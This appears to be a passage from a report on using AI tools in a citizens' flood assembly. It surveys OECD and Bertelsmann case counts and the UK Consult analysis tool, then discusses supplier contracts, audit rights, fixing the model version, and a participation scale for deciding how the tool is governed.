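The OECD and the Bertelsmann Stiftung, a German foundation, collected 50 cases of AI in citizen participation from 22 countries. The foundation's *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Citizen Participation* (2026) reports that the most common use, with 15 cases, was making sense of what people had written or said. Nine cases were chatbots that help people find information, and eight were translation. The other six uses, including transcription, moderation and facilitation, had two to four cases each. Suggesting options is not one of the nine types of use, so the flood assembly has few precedents for that part of its work.

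The OECD's *Opportunities for AI tools to improve and enhance citizen participation in policymaking* draws on 50 cases found through desk research and cautions that the findings do not generalise. Of those cases, 32 were pilots or one-off projects. Even so, the most common use of AI in them is close to what people in Germany liked least, so organisers should explain it with particular care.

Governments want AI to help analyse consultation responses because the work is slow. A British consultation with 30,000 responses typically takes 25 analysts three months. The government tested a tool called Consult on responses to a Scottish consultation about non-surgical cosmetic procedures. The tool identified themes well and sped up the review, but it had difficulty finding themes that were missing, and analysts wanted more control over some steps. In Cambridge, England, council staff estimated that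 a similar tool halved the time they spent analysing residents' comments.

These projects saved officials time, but participants in an assembly can also check the output themselves. If they receive only a finished summary, it can become a "layer of plastic wrap" between people and their own work, in the words of a practitioner quoted by Chwalisz and colleagues. In Esch-sur-Alzette, facilitators reviewed the multilingual summaries. An assembly that does the same should name the reviewer for each language and publish the corrections, so that members can see whether one language needed far more corrections than the others.

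### Who controls the tool

All these rights depend on the contract with the supplier. Weinberg reports that public bodies often lack the staff to evaluate these tools, and that they routinely waive their right to audit them or use it poorly. There is also no established international certification standard for AI in deliberation. If the supplier refuses to reveal the instructions or the logs, the flood assembly cannot enforce its rules.

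The council should therefore secure the right to inspect the system, export the data, keep the same version and stop using it at any time. The council should not write the model's instructions, because it favours building a wall. The facilitators can draft them and switch the model off when something goes wrong, but the assembly should decide what the model may do.

Somebody has to buy the tool before the lottery has chosen any members, so members cannot help make the initial choice. The organisers can instead sign a short contract, explain the choice at the first meeting and let members accept, change or reject it.

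Ovadya and colleagues offer a useful scale for how much power this gives the members. They designed it for decisions about AI by companies and regulators, but it also fits this case:

| Level | How it would apply to the flood assembly's tool |
|---|---|
| 0 | The council decides alone |
| 1 | Members advise the council |
| 2 | Members write the rules, and the council can change or veto them only by a procedure fixed in advance |
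| 3 | Members' rules are binding |
| 4 | Certain events automatically trigger a new binding decision |
| 5 | Members also control when and how such decisions are made |

Level 4 seems right for the tool, even though the assembly can only make recommendations about the flooding. Ovadya and colleagues warn that binding decisions are risky when participants are poorly informed, so the auditor needs to brief members before they vote on the rules.

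One trigger is a new version of the model, because the rehearsal tested the old one. Organisers can avoid this by downloading a model with open weights and keeping it unchanged, if they have someone who can run it. Otherwise, if the supplier replaces the model a week before the weighing session, the organisers have no time to repeat the rehearsal, and all 40 members reflect on paper.
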